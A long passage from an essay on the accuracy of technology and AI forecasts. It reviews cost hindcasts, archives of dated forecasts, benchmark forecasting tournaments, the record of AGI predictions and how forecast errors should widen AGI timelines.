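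*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier estimate that the square root of the logarithmic error rises linearly with the horizon, at about 2.5% a year. Under that pattern, errors eventually grow faster than the horizon. Farmer and Lafond found no strong support in their data for errors growing faster than under their own formula.

There is less evidence at the horizons that matter most for AGI. Judging by the lengths of the series, 26 of the technologies have enough data for a ten-year hindcast, and only nine have enough for a twenty-year one. Of the 121 twenty-year hindcasts, 54 are for the price of American milk. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results, but that still leaves only nine technologies at twenty years.

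Dropping the 13 technologies without clear improvement also relied on the whole series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The remaining errors probably understate the risk that a promising trend stalls.

Replacing Moore's law with its main rival, Wright's law, does little to overcome these limits. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. If both laws give the same forecast, that is only slightly more reassuring than a forecast from one of them, because both can be wrong together, just as economic forecasters can all be surprised by the same recession.

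### From costs to dates

Dividing an error in log cost by the yearly rate of progress converts it into years of progress. The log cost of transistors had a drift (average yearly change) of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, so a typical shock equaled about half a year of progress. For solar panels, the drift was −0.10 and the volatility 0.15, so a typical shock equaled a year and a half. With ten years of data and correlated shocks, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is about 5.9 times the yearly volatility, or nearly three years of progress for transistors and nine for solar panels.

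Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, roughly in proportion to their rate of improvement. Measured in years of progress at each technology's usual rate, the shocks are no larger for fast technologies than for slow ones. Rapid progress in AI would thus be a reason to expect large errors in forecasts of what AI can do by a given year but not, on this evidence, larger errors in forecasts of when it will reach a given capability.

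Even a steady trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. With 33 years of data on solar panels by 2013, Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The same formula gives an 80% interval for the 2023 price of about 15% to about 93% of the 2013 price.

Equal errors in the rate of progress also produce unequal errors in the date. Suppose a technology would reach some threshold in ten years at the expected rate. It would take 6.7 years if progress were 50% faster and 20 years if progress were 50% slower. The median stays at ten years, but the late tail is longer than the early one, even when the two dates are expressed as ratios to the median (0.67 and 2).

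### Experts and models on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of this kind with expert judgment in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They studied six energy technologies for which experts had already given ranges of future costs. They made model forecasts from several past years, using Moore's law or Wright's law, and checked both the experts' and the models' forecasts against 2019 costs. The models' ranges contained the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer.

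All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The study attributes this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. A model that extends past trends can't predict such a change, and the experts didn't either. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models'.

Six technologies in one sector, all scored in the same year, are closer to one or two independent cases than to six, because broad subsidies for clean energy would make every forecast miss in the same direction. The direction of the errors also conflicts with other evidence. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond also mention that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for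 several decades. A forecaster who had learned from nuclear power to expect costs above forecasts would have done even worse on the technologies that Meng and colleagues studied.

Expert judgment remains hard to avoid for new technologies. As CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out, it is often the only source available when nobody has yet collected data, as is usually the case for emerging technologies.

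### Archives of dated forecasts

Archives of dated forecasts cover events, such as the first working example of a device, that are more like the arrival of AGI than anything in a cost series. Some of these archives go back decades.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. The work came from the Tauri Group, an American consultancy. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group verified 310 forecasts in its first project. In a 2012 extension, it extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents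 and could verify 1,055 of them.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the scoring rule used by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013, a time ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 or more years ahead.

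These rates allow a rough estimate of the spread. If the time ratios had a median of 1 and followed a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, a success rate of 38% would imply an 80% interval from a little under half the forecast wait to a little over twice it, and a rate of 14% would imply one from about a ninth of the wait to nine times it. Timing errors alone are unlikely to explain the wider interval. Many of the predicted events had probably not happened when the researchers checked, and some never will.

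The fall in the success rate at longer horizons is a problem for the random-walk formula. The tolerance is 30% of the horizon, so it grows from 18 months on a five-year forecast to six years on a twenty-year one. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, errors grow proportionally less than the horizon, so longer forecasts should have passed this test more often. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts*, a follow-up on longer forecasts by Mullins, one of the same researchers, found that forecasts up to 10 years, from 11 to 20 and beyond 20 did equally well.

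Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to put events too early as too late, which is evidence against re-centring. But if the comparison leaves out events that haven't happened yet, events may in fact tend to happen later than forecast.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, were much more optimistic about long-range forecasts. They gathered 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology for about 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts for accuracy from 0 to 1. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any country had built and qualified the system, someone was selling it, or an army was using it, even experimentally.

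The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

Different scoring rules explain at least part of the gap between 0.76 and the 14% of Fye and colleagues. Kott and Perconti gave full marks for any arrival up to 2020. Under the 30% rule, a technology forecast in 1995 for 2020 would have to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027, so one that arrived in 2005 would count as a failure. The military scores show that most of the technologies arrived by the deadline, but not how many years early, so they can't be used to calculate a time ratio.

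Other choices could have raised the scores. Kott and Perconti excluded predictions that were too vague to assess, and the scorers gave partial credit. But the researchers could have lowered the scores by rewriting cautious statements, such as that a system might exist if research went well, as flat predictions that it would. The paper also appeared two years before the deadline, so some predictions still had a little time to come true.

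The study also doesn't count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation. This matters particularly for early AGI, because a widened interval should allow for a technology that arrives when everyone thought it was decades away, and such a technology wouldn't appear in any list of forecasts.

Kott and Perconti review three other long-range records. The first is TechCast, which forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. Its reported error at ten years is +3/−1 years, which would put a typical forecast inside the 30% tolerance that most of the Tauri Group's forecasts missed. The figure is reported without the number of forecasts that fell within that range. The second is a set of 18 predictions from 1981 about mental health care over thirty years, of which 13 proved right. Guessing by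 coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

The third is the best known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Albright suggests that accurate long-range forecasts were possible in computing because its trends were already visible in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found computing and robotics easier to forecast. Together with the military results, these findings give some reason to expect smaller errors for AI than for technology in general. The evidence is stronger for AI hardware than for the capabilities of AI systems.

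### Muehlhauser's objections

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed these archives for the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. The foundation had commissioned the study by Mullins because existing studies were so limited, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from too.

Muehlhauser's most basic complaint is that many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that could only pass IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. Different answers could change the arrival date by decades, so the forecast has no definite error to use in a prediction interval.

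Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. The follow-up study found two sources for the American population aged 14 and over in 2000, but their figures differed substantially, and one source counted only people aged 15 and over.

Muehlhauser also objects that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, but this matters less here because an empirical interval doesn't need them. It is still hard to know what a point forecast meant. A writer in 1967 who said that something would exist "by 2000" may have meant an even chance or near certainty. If most forecasters meant near certainty, technologies that arrived before the stated dates don't show that the forecasters' median dates were too late.

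It is also hard to know how difficult the questions were. Forecasters can build a good record by predicting things that almost everyone expects. Researchers have tried to adjust for this by comparing forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by the comparisons in Fye and colleagues or in Mullins, which weakens Mullins's finding that long-range forecasts beat an uninformed guess. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because usually nobody planned to check their forecasts.

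The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in a large study of expert political judgment. His questions were precise, the experts gave probabilities, and some forecasts looked as far as 25 years ahead. When he published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates, and none of the 25-year ones had. Results for the longer forecasts, published in 2023, cover elections, borders, weapons and defence budgets, so even a good record would be only indirect evidence about technology forecasts.

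### Scaling to ten or twenty years

For a measured quantity with a steady trend, such as the cost of computing, a forecaster can estimate long-horizon errors by multiplying short-horizon errors by a factor from Farmer and Lafond's formulas. The table assumes ten years of data, but this assumption doesn't affect the square-root rule.

| Rule for scaling the typical error | 1 to 10 years | 1 to 20 years | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 20 years |
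|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the horizon | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Independent shocks | 4.3 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 5.7 | 9.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Three-year errors are a better starting point than one-year errors for estimating ten-year errors. Whether shocks carry over greatly affects how much errors grow between one year and ten, but hardly affects how much they grow between three years and ten, because most of the effect has already appeared by the third year. A forecaster who starts from three-year errors therefore doesn't need to know θ, which Farmer and Lafond could not estimate precisely.

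Time ratios need different treatment because they already divide the error by the horizon. Under the correlated formula, the typical proportional error shrinks as the horizon lengthens, so applying three-year time ratios unchanged to a twenty-year forecast would make the interval about 1.6 times too wide. The success rates reported by Fye and colleagues suggest that proportional errors grow with the horizon, while those reported by Mullins suggest that they stay about the same. Leaving the ratios unchanged is a reasonable compromise if the forecaster also tries much wider and much narrower spreads.

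A bias measured over a short horizon is much riskier to extend to a long one. If progress has been 10% faster than forecast for three years, extending the difference to twenty years assumes that its cause will last. Energy costs fell faster than forecast, but long hindcasts across many technologies slightly overestimated progress, and dated forecasts missed about equally in both directions. These records don't support moving technology forecasts in general toward earlier dates.

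The formulas also assume that the forecaster knows what level the trend has to reach. Solar power becomes cheaper than coal at a definite price, but nobody knows how much computing AGI requires or what score on which test would show its arrival. Even a perfect twenty-year forecast of the price of computing would not remove that uncertainty, and errors in price forecasts don't measure it at any horizon.

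## The record of errors in forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasts of particular steps in AI progress can now be checked against results. The error is measured in percentage points for a forecast of a test score and as a time ratio for a forecast of a date. For a forecast of a whole path, the error is in pace, which is how far AI has moved along the path divided by how far it was forecast to move. AGI timelines are forecasts of dates, but most of the scored AI forecasts are of test scores one or two years ahead.

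### Test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports how the first forecasts, made about ten months ahead, turned out.

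The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on the video benchmark and somewhat slower on the one that uses images altered to fool the system.

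The MATH forecast would have been too high, rather than too low, if the deadline had been one day earlier. The 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023).

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the distribution's width. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that distribution.

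A year later some forecasters did much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The public forecasting platform Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again, but the MATH result was within their range. Re-centring Steinhardt's MATH forecast by adding the previous year's error of 38 points would have been a mistake, because it would have put the forecast above 100%.

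The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were subject specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table gives the participants' probabilities for four AI outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

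| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the chances of a result at least that good, progress was faster than both groups expected in all four cases. An 80% interval with 10% in each tail would have contained three of the four outcomes for the experts and one for the superforecasters. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the AI errors. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

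The institute's 2026 panel also seems to have underestimated progress. Its median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but a system scored 33% on one set of them. That set may not be representative, so this error is less certain than the others.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, during that period. The starting scores in the table include o3's where Epoch AI gives them. The last column is the actual gain divided by the forecast gain.

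| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

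The typical error was small, and the large errors included both overestimates and underestimates. The score on SWE-bench Verified may have fallen short of the 88% forecast because of faults in the test. In February 2026 OpenAI reported flawed tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it had audited. Those flawed problems make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark, so 88% may have been higher than a system could legitimately score.

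The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

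People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. So forecasters' accuracy on next year's scores is little help in choosing between their AGI timelines.

The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear outcomes by June 2023. The errors showed no bias overall, but benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers were lower. Prieto doubts that all of these were good measures of AI progress, since one series of questions tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

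Prieto's results also suggest that the intervals did not extend far enough toward slow progress. When the outcome was below the median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, it would be four times as likely to be between them. He found no difference in accuracy between questions less than a year ahead and questions about two years ahead, but that range is much too short to show how errors grow over decades.

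### Dates

Some errors in forecasting benchmark scores can be restated as errors in dates. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to be above 50% by June 2025, nearly four years away. A system passed 50% in ten months, so the time ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) was roughly 0.2. The olympiad result also came early, less than three years after the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ended. That was at about the 9th percentile of the experts' distribution over dates and the 2nd percentile of the superforecasters'.

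Another set of date forecasts looks much better. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked 352 experts for 90% intervals for the dates of AI milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only one interval had turned out wrong by 2023. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then. However, milestones could still arrive later than the intervals that extended beyond 2023, and very wide intervals will contain nearly any outcome. According to the article, a second survey in 2022 also made the experts look less impressive.

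Forecasts of AGI itself have the longest record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. By 2012, 15 of the dates had passed without AGI. Predictions commonly differed by fifty years, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. In both groups, many predictions put AGI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made: 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The failed predictions had a similar pattern.

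Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions were within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that anyone with an AI timeline should dramatically increase its uncertainty, which is an argument for widening forecasts rather than re-centring them.

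Part of the bias in these failed predictions may come from who makes public predictions. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. If so, moving AGI timelines later based on the errors in published predictions would be too large a correction for a survey or tournament in which everyone has to answer.

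The habit of predicting AGI in about twenty years also makes the time ratio hard to interpret. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035 and a forecaster, using the same reasoning each time, predicted it "in twenty years" in 1975, 2015 and 2030. The time ratios would be 3, 1 and 0.25, and the differences would come entirely from the dates of the forecasts.

### Pace

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group divided actual progress by predicted progress for each measure in the scenario and found that AI in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later said the figure was "more like 75%". At a constant 65%, everything in the scenario would take about 1.5 times as long as predicted.

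The result depends on how the group averages the 15 numerical predictions. A simple average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the predictions concern computing power, which the group considers less informative than AI's abilities, so it averaged within categories first, which gave figures from 58% to 66%.

Some of the individual grades are also debatable. AI 2027 predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace in the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error. Growth was 104% of the pace in a central path from the underlying model.

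The forecast of AI's contribution to research speed received an especially low grade. One of the graders wrote on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the estimated speed-up at the start of 2025 had been revised, rather than because growth was slow afterwards. The forecasters had therefore misjudged the starting point as well as later progress. AI 2027 also described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, so actual progress at 65% of its pace doesn't mean that those medians were too early by the same proportion.

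By November 2026 the same group thought that AI was ahead of the scenario in one respect, how much it was speeding up research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

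Outsiders can't check much of this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). There is evidence that progress on practical work is slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 had predicted. Both findings could be right, because METR's estimate uses scores on well-specified tests, while Naam's figures come from messier work.

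The table summarizes the main records.

| Record | Horizon | Resolved items | Direction of errors | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, Hypermind forecasts for 2022 | About 10 months | 4 scores | 3 faster, 1 slower | 2 of 4 far outside |
| Steinhardt, his own forecasts for 2023 | About a year | 2 scores | 1 faster, 1 slower | Both near the middle |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | About 2–3 years | 3 scores, 1 date | All faster | 80% intervals: experts 3 of 4, superforecasters 1 of 4 |
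| Epoch AI, survey of 421 people | About a year | 5 scores | 4 faster (2 of them barely), 1 slower | Not reported |
| Prieto, Metaculus forecasts | Mostly up to 2 years | 69 mixed | Scores faster, computing and papers slower | Too narrow on the slow side |
| AI Futures Project, AI 2027 | Up to 9 months | 15 measures | Slower on average | No intervals |
| Armstrong and Sotala, AGI predictions | Often 15–25 years | 15 expired dates | All slower | Not tested |

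### Forecasts that have not resolved

Whether a record of forecast dates shows them to be too early or too late depends on when someone checks it. Suppose forecasters expect ten milestones to arrive in year 10, but the milestones arrive in years 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12½, 17, 25 and 33. These errors are balanced in proportion, because one milestone takes about a third of the forecast time, another takes about three times the forecast time, and the rest pair up in the same way.

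By year five, only two milestones have arrived, with time ratios of 0.3 and 0.4, so the forecasters appear to have underestimated progress every time. Scaling a 20-year AGI forecast by the average of those ratios would cut it to seven years. By year ten, five have arrived, all early, with a median ratio of 0.6. The late arrivals enter the record only gradually, the last in year 33.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival methods, which count each of these patients as having lived at least that long. The same approach works for forecasts. The Kaplan–Meier method, one of the most common, estimates the share of events with a time ratio above *r*:

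share above *r* = product of (1 − 1/*n*) over all observed ratios up to *r*,

where *n* is the number of forecasts whose ratios are known to be at least as large as the observed one. In year five of the example, *n* is 10 for the first arrival and 9 for the second. The estimated share above 0.4 is 9/10 × 8/9, or 80%. That is correct, and it leaves the median unknown, somewhere above 0.5.

The method is more useful when forecasts have different horizons, because some have been unresolved for much longer than others relative to their predicted waits.

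| Forecast wait | What has happened | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Arrived after 4 years | 0.4 |
| 10 years | Nothing after 5 years | Above 0.5 |
| 5 years | Arrived after 4 years | 0.8 |
| 5 years | Nothing after 6 years | Above 1.2 |
| 2 years | Arrived after 3 years | 1.5 |

The three milestones that have arrived have a median ratio of 0.8. With all five forecasts, the estimated share above 0.4 is 80%. Three forecasts are known to have ratios of at least 0.8, and one of them is exactly 0.8, so the estimated share above 0.8 is two-thirds of 80%, or 53%. The share first falls below half at 1.5, so including the two milestones that haven't arrived raises the median to 1.5, and the typical milestone looks late rather than early.

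This correction assumes that unresolved forecasts are otherwise like the resolved ones. The assumption fails if, for example, AI progress speeds up, because most unresolved forecasts are recent. The method also cannot estimate the late tail beyond the longest wait so far without assuming a shape for the distribution.

Even if we assume a shape for the distribution of errors, we can't tell from a record covering only a few years how much to re-centre forecasts and how much to widen them. Suppose 20% of milestones have arrived within half the forecast time, and that the ratio of actual to forecast time follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale. This fits both a median ratio of 1 with an 80% interval from 0.35 to 2.9 and a median of 2 with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 17. In the second case, half of milestones would take more than twice as long as forecast, even though every arrival so far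 has been early.

Records of AGI predictions are biased in the other direction, because until AGI arrives, a prediction can be proved wrong only by being too early. A 1970 prediction of AGI by 1990 has a time ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) of at least 2.8, and a 2006 prediction of AGI by 2046 has one of at least 0.5. If AGI arrived in 2030, the ratios would be 3 and 0.6. Survival methods can't estimate the median ratio from these records because every ratio is still only a lower bound.

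Predictions with deadlines provide a little more information. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions for the following year as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If we treat each deadline as the forecast date, about half the events happened on time or early, which would be consistent with a median ratio near 1. But people who publish predictions probably choose events they think are more likely than not, and a miss doesn't show how late the event was.

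### Revisions

Forecasters change their AGI timelines much more often than they can score them. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers have moved earlier, while Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. A revision is indirect evidence about the old forecast, because

error of the old forecast = revision + error of the new forecast.

If a forecaster moves a median from 2040 to 2032, the revision is −8 years. If AGI then arrives in 2036, the old forecast was four years too late and the new one four years too early. The revision was in the right direction but twice as large as the old forecast's error. A revision is a good estimate of the old forecast's error only if the new forecast is unbiased, which nobody can check before AGI arrives.

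Revisions are a better guide to spread. If forecasters use their information well, their revisions are unrelated to the errors that remain, so

variance of old errors = variance of revisions + variance of remaining errors.

The typical size of a forecaster's revisions therefore sets a minimum width for their timeline. If their median typically moves by a year each quarter and the moves are independent, the total change over four years has a standard deviation of four years. A forecaster who revised by that much but gave AGI's date a standard deviation of two years would be overconfident, judging by their own record.

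The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed direction in this way. Their timelines grew longer during 2025, then shorter in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and slightly shorter again in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a leading company's human researchers before 2029. By November, he and his co-authors all thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also moved toward later dates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Reversals like these favour widening the forecast interval over shifting it by a fixed amount in either direction.

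A median date can also move later just because time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and gives a median of ten years. If a year goes by without AGI, the median is still ten years away, so the date moves one year later even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the rate of progress. This could explain part of the change on Metaculus. The date can also move because different people answer a survey or because people change what they count as AGI.

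Forecasters also react late and influence each other. After METR's report on Anthropic, many moved their dates at once. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought much of this was people catching up with evidence they should have used months before. When several forecasters revise because of the same report, they provide little more evidence than one would. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026, so this shift began before METR's report.

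### Do the old errors still apply?

Steinhardt's two rounds, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey contain 14 benchmark results in total. That is more than the nine needed for an 80% interval with equal tails, but their errors are far from independent. Six of the 14 results are on MATH or MMLU, and one new model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. If the average correlation between the errors were 0.5, all 14 would provide about as much information on bias as two independent errors. Prieto's 69 questions are more varied, but partly because they include measures that may have little to do with AGI.

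The errors also change quickly. METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Someone who had used the slower rate for a two-year forecast in early 2024 would have underestimated the task length by a factor of about 22. The error in timing is smaller, since AI would have reached the forecast length in about 45% of the predicted time (89/196).

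That error would justify moving a forecast's dates much earlier if the forecast still used the slower growth rate and the faster growth continued. Most forecasters have already accounted for the faster rate, so adjusting their forecasts for this error would count the evidence twice. Even experienced forecasters can still underestimate progress, though. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast of the time horizon for the whole year that already looked too low by early March.

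Forecast errors also vary in size with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and found that it was around 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seemed to be a third to a half as long as on METR's. AGI would have to do both kinds of work, so errors from easily checked benchmarks could make early AGI look more likely than errors from ordinary work would.

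Deliberate pauses are another recent change. OpenAI interrupted some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. Lifland and colleagues do not account for any substantial slowdown of this kind in their dates. Longer or wider pauses would delay AGI, while AI systems that speed up AI research would bring it forward. Most of the scored forecasts were for 2025 or before, when neither had much effect, so their errors are a poor guide to how far either could move the date.

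## What widening does to the probability of early AGI

Widening an AGI timeline raises the probability that AGI arrives by any given date before the forecaster's median, and lowers it for any date after the median. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 should therefore give a higher probability to AGI within ten years, while someone who expects it around 2030 should give a lower one.

### Current timelines

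The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has one of the later timelines. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

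Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is well known for short timelines. He forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his January 2026 median as December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's as January 2035. Both have since moved their medians earlier. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who argues for what he calls broad timelines, has a median of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

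The forecasting group Sentinel asked its members about superintelligence, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. It defined superintelligence as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Same | 2035 | – |
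| Ord, 2026 | Could take over; doubles scientific progress | 2038 | 80%: 3 to 100 years away |
| Sentinel | Superintelligence | 2039 | 2028 to 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Institute's definition, if before 2100 | 2047 | – |
| Institute's experts | Same | 2050 | 50%: 2039 to 2065 |

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sentinel's median date for superintelligence is eleven years earlier than the median date the institute's experts gave for AGI, even though superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI as the institute defines it.

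### The widening formula

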